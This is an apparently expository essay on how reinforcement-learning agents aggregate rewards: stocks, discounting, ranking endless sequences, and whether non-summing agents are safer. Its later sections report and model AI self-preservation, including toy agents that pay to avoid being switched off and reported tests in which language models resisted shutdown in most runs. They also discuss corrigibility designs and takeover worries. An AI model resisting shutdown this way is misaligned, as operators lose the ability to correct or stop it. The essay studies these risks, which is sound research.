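Without a discount, the stock is a running total of rewards. With a discount, dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones, as it did for the best reward so far. The agent plans backwards using the full probability distribution of its future return, and its policy depends on the state and the stock.

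Marthe and colleagues proved that, without the stock, exact planning of this kind is possible only for the mean and exponential utilities. Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that an agent that tracks the stock can optimise any expected utility of its total reward if the number of steps is limited and there is no discount. This covers Megiddo's gambler and an agent that wants only to maximise its chance of passing some threshold.

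With discounting, the method also requires that multiplying all returns by the discount factor γ never reverses the agent's preference between two distributions of returns. A penalty proportional to the distance from a target satisfies this condition, but the gambler's logarithmic utility doesn't. Whenever the condition fails, there is an environment where planning backwards can choose a worse policy. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the condition could be removed if the agent's memory also recorded how much discounting has already taken place.

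The stock also makes it easy to ask for an exact amount of something. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, its utility is $-|x|$, where $x$ is its final stock, and there is no discount. If the initial stock is −3, the agent does best by picking exactly three apples, which brings the stock to 0. If the initial stock is −2, the same agent picks two. Written as a sum, the three-apple goal gives a reward of 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for each apple after that. Without the stock, a designer might have to train a separate agent for each number of apples. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained one agent to play the video game Pong and could make it aim for different scores by changing its initial stock.

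The stock helps only with goals that depend on the total. An agent that judges a sequence by its largest reward has to remember that reward instead.

### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent needs rewards while it is learning. Once its policy is fixed, it can act on the state alone, so its owner can remove the equipment that measured the rewards. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose policy depends on its accumulated rewards must keep receiving rewards for as long as it acts, even after it stops learning.

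In their example, each reward has two parts, which we can think of as the amounts two people receive. The agent wants to be fair, so it scores a run by the smaller of the two people's totals. It first chooses between a risky path and a safe one. The risky path gives 4 to one person at random, and the agent then decides who gets another 4. The safe path can end with 3 for each person.

If the agent can see who received the first 4, it takes the risky path and gives the second 4 to the other person. Both end up with 4, so it always scores 4. Suppose the owner removes the reward sensor but leaves the policy unchanged. The agent still takes the risky path, but it can only guess who needs the second 4. Half the time it guesses wrong, so one person gets 8, the other gets nothing, and the score is 0. Its average score falls to 2. If the agent had known from the start that it wouldn't see its rewards,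 it would have taken the safe path and scored 3.

| Situation | Path | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees its rewards | Risky | 4 |
| Agent expected to see them but can't | Risky | 2 |
| Agent planned to act without them | Safe | 3 |

A program that plays a video game or trades online can still receive its rewards after training, but a robot may not. Vamplew and Foale cite robots that use cameras to guide them in folding clothes, opening doors or handling fluids, but whose training rewards came from extra equipment such as thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers. If a robot was trained in simulation, its rewards may have depended on quantities that no real-world sensor measures.

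To fix this, Vamplew and Foale suggest a reward model, which learns during training to predict the reward for each step. Adding the model only after training would not help in the example, because it would predict the average reward for the first step of the risky path, which is 2 for each person. The agent has never encountered a stock of (2, 2) and can't tell from it who received the 4. They therefore recommend using the model's predictions during training as well, so that the agent learns to take the safe path.

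An agent has this problem only when its goal depends on past rewards that it can't work out from what it observes and does. The museum guide has to remember which joke it told, but it doesn't need a reward signal to know that. An agent also doesn't need to see its rewards if its total is the same every time it reaches a given state, as it may be when nothing is left to chance. In the example, keeping the sensor raises the average score from 3 to 4, so the owner should keep it only if that extra point per run is worth more than the sensor costs.

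## What happens when the sequence never ends?

Suppose an agent can choose between two endless jobs, one paying 1 at every step and the other paying 2. The second is plainly better, but without a discount both sums are infinite, so comparing totals can't rank them. Some sequences, such as (1, −1, 1, −1, …), have no total because the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Ramsey ran into this problem in 1928. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) recounts that he objected to discounting but still used a discount rate in some of his calculations. Without one, the largest total could be infinite, and many different savings plans could reach it. Economists have also done most of the later work, in which each entry in the sequence is the well-being of one generation. The same mathematics applies to an agent's rewards.

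### Discounts, averages and running totals

A discount keeps both sums finite. With γ = 0.99, the two jobs are worth 100 and 200. An agent that doesn't want to discount can use the long-run average instead,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n}{n},$$

which is 1 for the first job and 2 for the second.

A third method, overtaking, compares running totals. One sequence is at least as good as another if, from some step on, its running total is never lower. Bowling and colleagues compare policies this way, using expected totals. They prove that a policy with a higher average always overtakes one with a lower average. When the averages are equal, the ranking usually depends on the total amount by which each policy's rewards exceed that average. This amount is 4 for (5, 1, 1, …) and 0 for (1, 1, 1, …).

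| First sequence | Second sequence | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | Long-run average | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2, …) | (1, 1, 1, 1, …) | First | First | First |
| (5, 1, 1, 1, …) | (1, 1, 1, 1, …) | First | Tie | First |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | (0, 1, 0, 1, …) | First | Tie | First |
| (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) | (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) | First | Tie | No verdict |
| (−1000, 1, 1, 1, …) | (0, 0, 0, 0, …) | Second | First | First |

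The main weakness of the average, shown in the second row, is that no finite stretch of rewards affects it. An agent that judges by the average and could earn 1 per step by starting work would have no reason to start now rather than in a million steps. In the fourth row, the running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, so the lead changes at every step and overtaking ranks neither sequence above the other. The average can also fail to exist. If a 1 is followed by two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

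As the last row shows, both patient rules accept any finite loss in return for a permanent gain, however small. A gain of 0.001 per step offsets a loss of a million after a billion steps. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a rule like this could require the first generation to give up almost everything.

### Does the order of the steps matter?

The sequences in the third row contain the same rewards in a different order. Exchanging steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4, and so on turns (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into (0, 1, 0, 1, …). But the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, so the first sequence is ahead half the time and never behind. Overtaking is neutral about any finite number of exchanges, because the running totals agree once the exchanges are over. Here the exchanges never end. (A stricter version of overtaking requires the lead to stay above some positive amount, and it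 leaves this pair unranked.)

The preference for the first sequence looks like impatience, and a designer might want to rule it out. Lauwers explains why this is costly. Take three sequences:

- a = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- b = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- c = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

Exchanging the first two entries of a gives b, so a and b tie. If a and c also tie, then so do b and c. Both b and c start with 0, and stationarity, one of the conditions in Koopmans's theorem, requires them to remain tied when that 0 is deleted. Deleting it turns b into (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and c into a. Since a ties with c, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) must tie with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), although its first entry is higher and all the others are the same. The agent must therefore give up either stationarity or the principle that more reward at one step, with no less at any other, is better.

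Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, give the preference a more appealing interpretation. They compare discounted sums and let γ approach 1. The first sequence leads by

$$1 - \gamma + \gamma^2 - \gamma^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1+\gamma},$$

which approaches 1/2. The second sequence is simply the first one delayed by a step, with a 0 filling the gap, and the cost of the delay equals the long-run average. A reward of 1/2 in the gap would compensate for it exactly. Their rule also ranks more pairs than overtaking does, and calls the pair in the table's fourth row a tie, but some pairs defeat it too.

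### Fairness between times

Could a better rule rank every pair without favouring early steps? The impossibility theorems use two conditions:

- Finite anonymity: exchanging the rewards at any two steps makes no difference.
- Strong Pareto: raising the reward at one or more steps, and lowering none, makes a sequence strictly better.

The discounted sum violates the first condition and the long-run average violates the second. Overtaking meets both, but it is incomplete.

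Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, published the first theorem, which he credited to Menahem Yaari. If rewards can be any number from 0 to 1, no complete and transitive ranking of endless sequences meets both conditions and is also continuous. A ranking is continuous if a strict preference stays the same whenever every entry changes by a small enough amount.

One proof of this has two steps. The first uses continuity to give each sequence a score. As $c$ rises from 0 to 1, the constant sequence $(c, c, c, \ldots)$ goes from no better than the given sequence to no worse, so continuity ensures that the two are equally good at some value of $c$. That value is the score. The second step is Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra's 2003 theorem that no numerical score, continuous or not, can meet both conditions if rewards can take at least two values.

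To see why, call the two values 0 and 1, and list all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each number $p$ between 0 and 1, let $x(p)$ be the sequence with a 1 at step $n$ if the $n$-th fraction is below $p$, and a 0 otherwise. Let $y(p)$ be $x(p)$ with one of its 0s changed to 1. By strong Pareto, $y(p)$ scores higher than $x(p)$, so there is a gap between their scores.

For any larger number $p'$, the sequence $x(p')$ has a 1 wherever $x(p)$ does, and infinitely many more. At most one exchange is needed to move the extra 1 in $y(p)$ to a step where $x(p')$ also has a 1, so $x(p')$ must score higher than $y(p)$. The gaps for different values of $p$ therefore never overlap. As with the lexicographic order earlier, there are too many values of $p$ for each to have its own gap, so this is impossible.

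### Rankings that nobody can write down

An agent needs only a ranking, not a score. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both conditions exist. He began with the comparisons the conditions require and extended them to all other pairs. The extension relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many selections without giving a rule for them.

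Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that this reliance is unavoidable. His argument is simplest when every reward is 0 or 1. Suppose that fair coin tosses determine every entry of two sequences, and that the ranking is measurable, which means roughly that there is a well-defined probability that it places the first sequence above the second. By a standard theorem, an event has probability 0 or 1 if swapping finitely many entries never affects whether it happens. Anonymity makes "the first sequence is better" such an event. It is as likely as "the second is better", and they can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0 and the two sequences tie with probability 1.

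If we flip the first entry of the first sequence, the result is just as random as before, so it too almost certainly ties with the second sequence, and therefore with the unflipped version. But strong Pareto requires one of those two versions to be better, so the ranking can't be measurable.

Robert Solovay had shown in 1970 that every set of real numbers can be measurable if mathematicians assume only a weaker form of the axiom of choice, which is enough for almost all of ordinary analysis. So the weaker form can't be used to prove that the ranking exists. Zame also proved that, even with the full axiom, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it meets the conditions. When rewards can be any number from 0 to 1, his theorems need only the weaker Pareto condition that raising every entry makes a sequence better.

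Zame wrongly claimed, in a preliminary result, that any ranking that is fair between times must leave almost all pairs tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, gives a counterexample that ranks almost every pair strictly. The step that fails is valid for measurable rankings, which is all the main theorems need.

Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. He considered complete and transitive rankings of sequences of 0s and 1s that satisfy finite anonymity. These rankings had to count an improvement only if it raised infinitely many entries. The proof, which Lauwers (2009) had circulated as a working paper, cuts the steps into blocks at an infinite set of points. One sequence has 1s in the odd-numbered blocks and the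 other has 1s in the even-numbered blocks. Whether or not the second sequence ranks higher, removing some of the cuts can reverse the result. If it does rank higher, for example, removing the first cut swaps the odd and even blocks. So no infinite set of cuts gives the same result for all its infinite subsets. This makes the collection of cut sets for which the second sequence ranks higher a non-Ramsey set, and proving that such a set exists also takes more than the weaker axiom.

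These theorems are about ranking every possible endless sequence, which few agents need to do. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. A very patient agent in such an environment can follow that policy without ranking every possible sequence.

Weakening the Pareto condition also helps. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, only require one sequence to be better than another when it is nowhere lower and is higher at all but finitely many steps. They prove that a numerical score with this property and finite anonymity exists exactly when the possible rewards contain no subset ordered like the integers, endless in both directions. The numbers from 0 to 1 contain such a subset (…, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …), so they rule out such a score, but one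 does exist for an agent with finitely many reward levels.

When the possible rewards are 1, 2, 3 and so on, their score works much like leximin. The sequence with fewer 1s ranks higher, ties are broken by fewer 2s, and so on, but once a reward occurs infinitely often, higher rewards stop counting. With rewards of 0 and 1, the same method makes the two alternating sequences tie, as the designer wanted, but it also makes a sequence with one 0 in every hundred steps tie with a sequence with ninety-nine 0s in every hundred.

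### Always one step too early

Other aggregation rules also have trouble with endless sequences. Suppose an agent may stop at any step $n$ for a reward of $1 - 1/n$, gets 0 at every other step, and counts only its best reward. Stopping at step 2 gives 0.5 and stopping at step 100 gives 0.99. Stopping one step later is always better, but never stopping gives 0, so there is no best plan. An agent that waits whenever waiting is better never stops, so it gets 0.

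A discount solves the problem. With γ = 0.99, the value of stopping at step $n$ is $0.99^{\,n-1}(1 - 1/n)$, which is highest at steps 10 and 11, where it is about 0.82. The undiscounted sum has no best plan either, so the original difficulty isn't specific to the maximum. At most one reward in each plan differs from 0, which makes the plan's sum equal to its maximum. An agent that goes by the long-run average is indifferent between all the plans, since each averages 0.

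The minimum is undefined for (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …), which has no lowest entry. A designer can substitute the infimum, the largest number that no entry falls below, but this is 0, so the sequence ties with (0, 0, 0, …) despite being better at every step. The long-run average also ties the two, even though the first sequence's running total grows without limit. Leximin starts by comparing the lowest entries, so it can't compare these sequences at all.

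A rule that gives priority to the earliest difference can always compare two reward sequences. Under this rule, the agent in the stopping problem takes 0.5 at step 2, the first step where it can gain anything, however large the later rewards are.

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls this a dictatorship of the present. A rule has this fault if, whenever it prefers one sequence to another, there is a step after which no changes to the rewards in either sequence could reverse the preference. The long-run average has the opposite fault, a dictatorship of the future. The discounted sum is less extreme than priority to the earliest difference, but it too is a dictatorship of the present when rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and one sequence's discounted sum is 0.1 higher, no changes after about 760 steps can reverse the preference.

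Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, presents axioms that rule out both dictatorships. The rules that satisfy them add a term for the distant future to a weighted sum of rewards. This can bring back the stopping problem. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step but can switch permanently to a project that yields 0 for ten steps and 2 per step from then on. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is higher the later the agent switches, because the project is worth only about 70% as much as carrying on. The long-run term is higher if the agent eventually switches, but it doesn't depend on when. So switching later is always better, but never switching is worse than switching late.

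### What the discount costs

Lauwers illustrates the price of discounting with a forest. If people cut it at a sustainable rate, every step brings a reward of 0.25. They can also cut lightly for $n$ steps, at 0.1 each, and then at full capacity for another $n$ steps, at 1 each, after which the forest is gone and every later reward is 0. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that a constant reward keeps its own value, the discounted sum of the second plan is

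$$0.1 + 0.9\,\gamma^n - \gamma^{2n}.$$

This reaches 0.3025 when $\gamma^n = 0.45$, which is more than 0.25. With γ = 0.99, the best time to start felling is after 79 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 only delays felling until 798 steps, and the forest still disappears. An agent that uses either overtaking or the long-run average preserves the forest.

The size of the discount also matters a lot over long periods. At a rate of 1.4% a year, a dollar invested now must return about \$16 in 200 years to be worth more than spending it today. At 2.7%, it must return about \$206. Koopmans defended discounting by arguing that it only denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption, which he called "perhaps a pity, but not a sin". That defence is harder to accept when later generations are left with nothing, as with the forest.

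When rewards are bounded, a discounted sum ranks every pair of endless sequences and guarantees a best plan for an agent with finitely many actions at each step. A discounted maximum has the same benefits, so they come from the discount rather than the addition. The need to handle endless sequences is therefore a reason to discount later rewards, but it adds little to the case for summing them.

An agent that values all its rewards equally should still discount later ones if its run might end before they arrive. If the run has a 1% chance of ending after each step, the agent should weight the reward at step $n$ by $0.99^{\,n-1}$, the probability of getting that far. But if a designer chooses γ = 0.99 only to keep the sum finite, and the agent will run much longer than such a run would last, the discount gives the agent a reason to fell the forest.

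## Would an agent that does not sum be safer?

An agent that sums its rewards has two tendencies that look dangerous in a capable machine. It has a reason to keep running, because every further step with a positive reward adds to its total. It also lets enough small gains outweigh a serious harm. If injuring someone has a reward of −1,000 and each step of ordinary work has a reward of 2, then 501 extra steps of work outweigh the injury.

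### One number or several

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. The reward could be as simple as +1 for each round pebble collected. To get more pebbles, an agent might learn to navigate, study the tides, persuade people to help, or found a pebble-collecting company.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compares Silver and colleagues' example of an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles to the well-known warning about a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity to make paperclips. It proposes giving the agent a separate reward for each concern, such as pebbles, safety and fairness. Silver and colleagues had argued that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of concerns, and that a solution to the general problem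 also covers special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, and that weights can't express every compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two concerns. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. No weights therefore select (4, 4), even though a designer who cares most about whichever concern does worst would prefer it.

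Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that, in their experiments on avoiding side effects, a safe policy was sometimes much harder to find with a single reward than with several. They argue that an agent that learns about each concern separately can also adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and can explain its choices, for example that it took a slightly slower route to halve the risk of a collision. One commenter asked what this adds beyond splitting the reward into several channels. Sutton had objected more strongly in 2015, telling them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

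This debate is mostly about how to combine different kinds of reward, not about whether to add rewards over time. Giving an agent separate rewards for pebbles and safety can stop pebbles from outweighing an injury, but the agent still gets more pebbles by running longer, so it still has an incentive to stay switched on. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their approach wouldn't guarantee control of a superhuman system.

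### Paying to stay on

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 2 per step for ten steps, but its operator will switch it off after step three. The agent can prevent this by accepting a first reward of 1 instead of 2. How it evaluates being switched off may depend on whether its history ends there or continues with rewards of 0.

| Rule | Switched off, history ends | Switched off, later rewards are 0 | Pays to stay on |
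|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The summing agent gives up 1 unit of reward to avoid being switched off, and would give up any amount below 14. But if its discount factor γ is below about 0.59, the later rewards are worth less than 1 at the first step, so it lets the operator switch it off.

The agent that judges a sequence by its highest reward is indifferent, but only because it expects nothing better than a 2. If staying on brings even a 1% chance of a single reward of 3, its expected maximum rises to 2.01. It will then accept any penalty to stay on, however large, because one terrible step can't lower its maximum, whereas the summing agent will accept only a limited penalty.

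The agent that judges a history by its worst reward pays if being off counts as a reward of 0, and refuses to pay if shutdown ends the history. In the second case, it has a reason to press the switch itself if any later step might bring less than 2, because ending the run early avoids that risk.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that covers all these cases, because it doesn't require the agent to sum anything. The theorem applies to an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off switch, has orderly preferences, plans backwards, and doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the switch. Such an agent will prevent the press if it prefers what happens when it stays on, and cause the press if it prefers what happens when it is off.

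Thorstad objects that a request to shut down changes the problem. The agent can learn of a danger from the request, and may also prefer histories in which it respects such requests. Suppose the request convinces our summing agent that staying on carries a 10% chance of a harm worth −200. Its expected total from staying on falls from 19 to −1, so it shuts down and takes the 6. This works only if the agent's rewards count the harm and it trusts the operator's judgement.

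### Goals an agent can finish

If wanting more reward is the problem, a designer might choose a goal that the agent can complete. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his objection that an agent that wants only ten paperclips will always see more value in becoming surer that it has ten than in stopping, and may take over a great many resources to do so.

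The earlier agent that was 90% sure of having received its 10 had the same problem, although each further attempt added only half as much as the one before. A small penalty for each attempt, say 0.01, would make it stop after six, because the seventh would add only about 0.008. But the agent would then be summing penalties over time, and the designer would have to choose a penalty that reflects the harm an attempt does to other people.

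A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some target. Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of a target of nine paperclips. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has made ten, it expects nine, which meets the target, so it needn't keep counting them. But Armstrong doesn't think this makes it safe, because building a machine that turns everything into paperclips would also meet the target, and the satisficer has no reason to reject that plan.

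The danger may not come from the aggregation rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that maximises the expected value of any fixed score for outcomes, such as the sum, maximum or minimum of the rewards in a history. It compares two robots that have no information about what their designer wants. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, which is probably catastrophic.

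They prove that under certain conditions, including that this contrast is large enough, a highly capable agent is safe only if its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what matters. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and can still produce something valuable. Where these conditions hold, replacing a sum with another fixed score isn't enough to make a highly capable agent safe.

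### Putting obedience first

A designer could instead reward the agent for obeying. In the switch-off example, the bonus would have to exceed 13, the difference between 19 and 6. If the run could last 100 steps, it would have to exceed 193. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that since the number of tasks has no limit, no fixed bonus is always enough, and obedience needs lexicographic priority. (With a discount factor of 0.99, the later rewards could never be worth more than 198, so a fixed bonus of 200 would do.)

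The top priority has to depend on the operator's instruction, because an agent that always preferred to be off would try to get itself switched off. Benavoli and colleagues think that "shut down when told" suits strict priority better than "do not kill". Every journey carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that gave "do not kill" strict priority might never drive. The same problem may arise with shutdown, because ordinary actions can also slightly affect the chance that an off switch works. Benavoli and colleagues leave to future work the role of time and the question of how to build such an agent.

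Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the most detailed design. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In each round of his model, the assistant can act without permission, shut itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the assistant off. It has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for approval.
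2. Leave the off switch working.
3. Send only true messages.
4. Avoid actions that change what could still be achieved afterwards.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi's combination is a weighted sum, although he calls it lexicographic. For example, if the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the fourth objective gives a penalty of either 0 or 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet his conditions for a single round. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting without permission scores −1, a difference of 14 after weighting. Acting could gain at most 8 from truthfulness, 3 from low impact and 2 from the task, or 13 in total, so the best policy always waits. If smaller penalties are possible, the fourth weight must be much larger. It must be more than 200 times the fifth if the smallest nonzero penalty is 0.01.

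Nayebi also proves that no single reward, added up with a discount, makes an agent corrigible in every environment where being off earns nothing, some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and tampering with the reward earns more than any honest work. But his own agent also maximises a discounted sum of one number per round, and it obeys because obedience counts towards that number.

### How far the guarantees reach

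Real systems have to learn their objectives, so Nayebi allows for error. With the weights above, suppose the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01 and the agent's policy falls at most 0.01 short of the best. The chance of a violation in one round is then at most about 12%. The theorem requires the limit on the learned total's error to hold for every possible history. He mentions mean-squared error in his abstract, but that is a kind of average, and it can be small even when a model is badly wrong about a rare emergency.

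Over many rounds, an agent might accept a violation now for the sake of later rewards. Nayebi's proof rules this out by requiring the margin of each safety objective to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma B_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest total the agent can score in a round. This is a severe condition. The margin for low impact can't exceed the fourth weight, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are larger still. So $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ must be below 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case, which neglects the need to raise the other weights as well. He suggests clipping the rewards for more patient agents, but if every round's total is clipped to a narrower range, the margins shrink too, and γ still has to stay below 1/2.

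His upper bound on the chance of a violation also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply the error term by about 1.1 billion. An agent outside these limits may still behave well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The original worry about sums can also return. If the agent earns a reward for deference in every round while it is on, and none once it is off, each extra round of waiting for approval adds to its total. It then has a reason to choose true messages that make a shutdown less likely. In the 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi suggests penalising the agent for changing the chance that someone presses the switch, or for changing its own values.

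Obedience doesn't guarantee good results either. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. If the human approves everything, even a perfectly corrigible assistant takes the action. For a single round, he proves that the assistant is beneficial on average if the human switches it off whenever that looks better and an immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average. For many rounds, his bound guarantees a benefit only if the task goes as well as possible in every round and there is no error.

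He also proves that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether that agent will ever break the rules. Such a program could also decide whether any computer program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. A program can still check whether an agent breaks the rules within a limited number of steps.

### What has been tested

Nayebi suggests ways to measure his five objectives in language models but reports no experiments, and Benavoli and colleagues don't test their lexicographic agent. Holtman (2019) ran simulations in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. He added a safety layer that removes a utility-maximising agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and proved that the layer works in a large class of environments without hostile forces. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents another method, which designers can apply to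 any goal. These proposals change what the agent maximises without requiring it to give up sums.

Thorstad describes tests of thirteen language models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. The models were solving mathematics problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, explaining to three models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. The wording of instructions had a large effect in these tests, but the tests didn't compare aggregation rules, so they can't show whether summing rewards caused the resistance.

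Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tested a design that uses summed rewards only to compare runs of the same length. They trained agents in small grid worlds to collect as many coins as possible for however long a run lasts, without preferring longer runs to shorter ones. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both counts. Thorstad objects that such agents can miss out on a lot of reward. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to reach a second coin, but the new kind presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

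An agent with no preference about the length of a run may still disobey. The measure that Cullen and colleagues use is highest when every possible length is equally likely, so in the switch-off example an agent with a perfect score would give something up to stay on in half of its runs.
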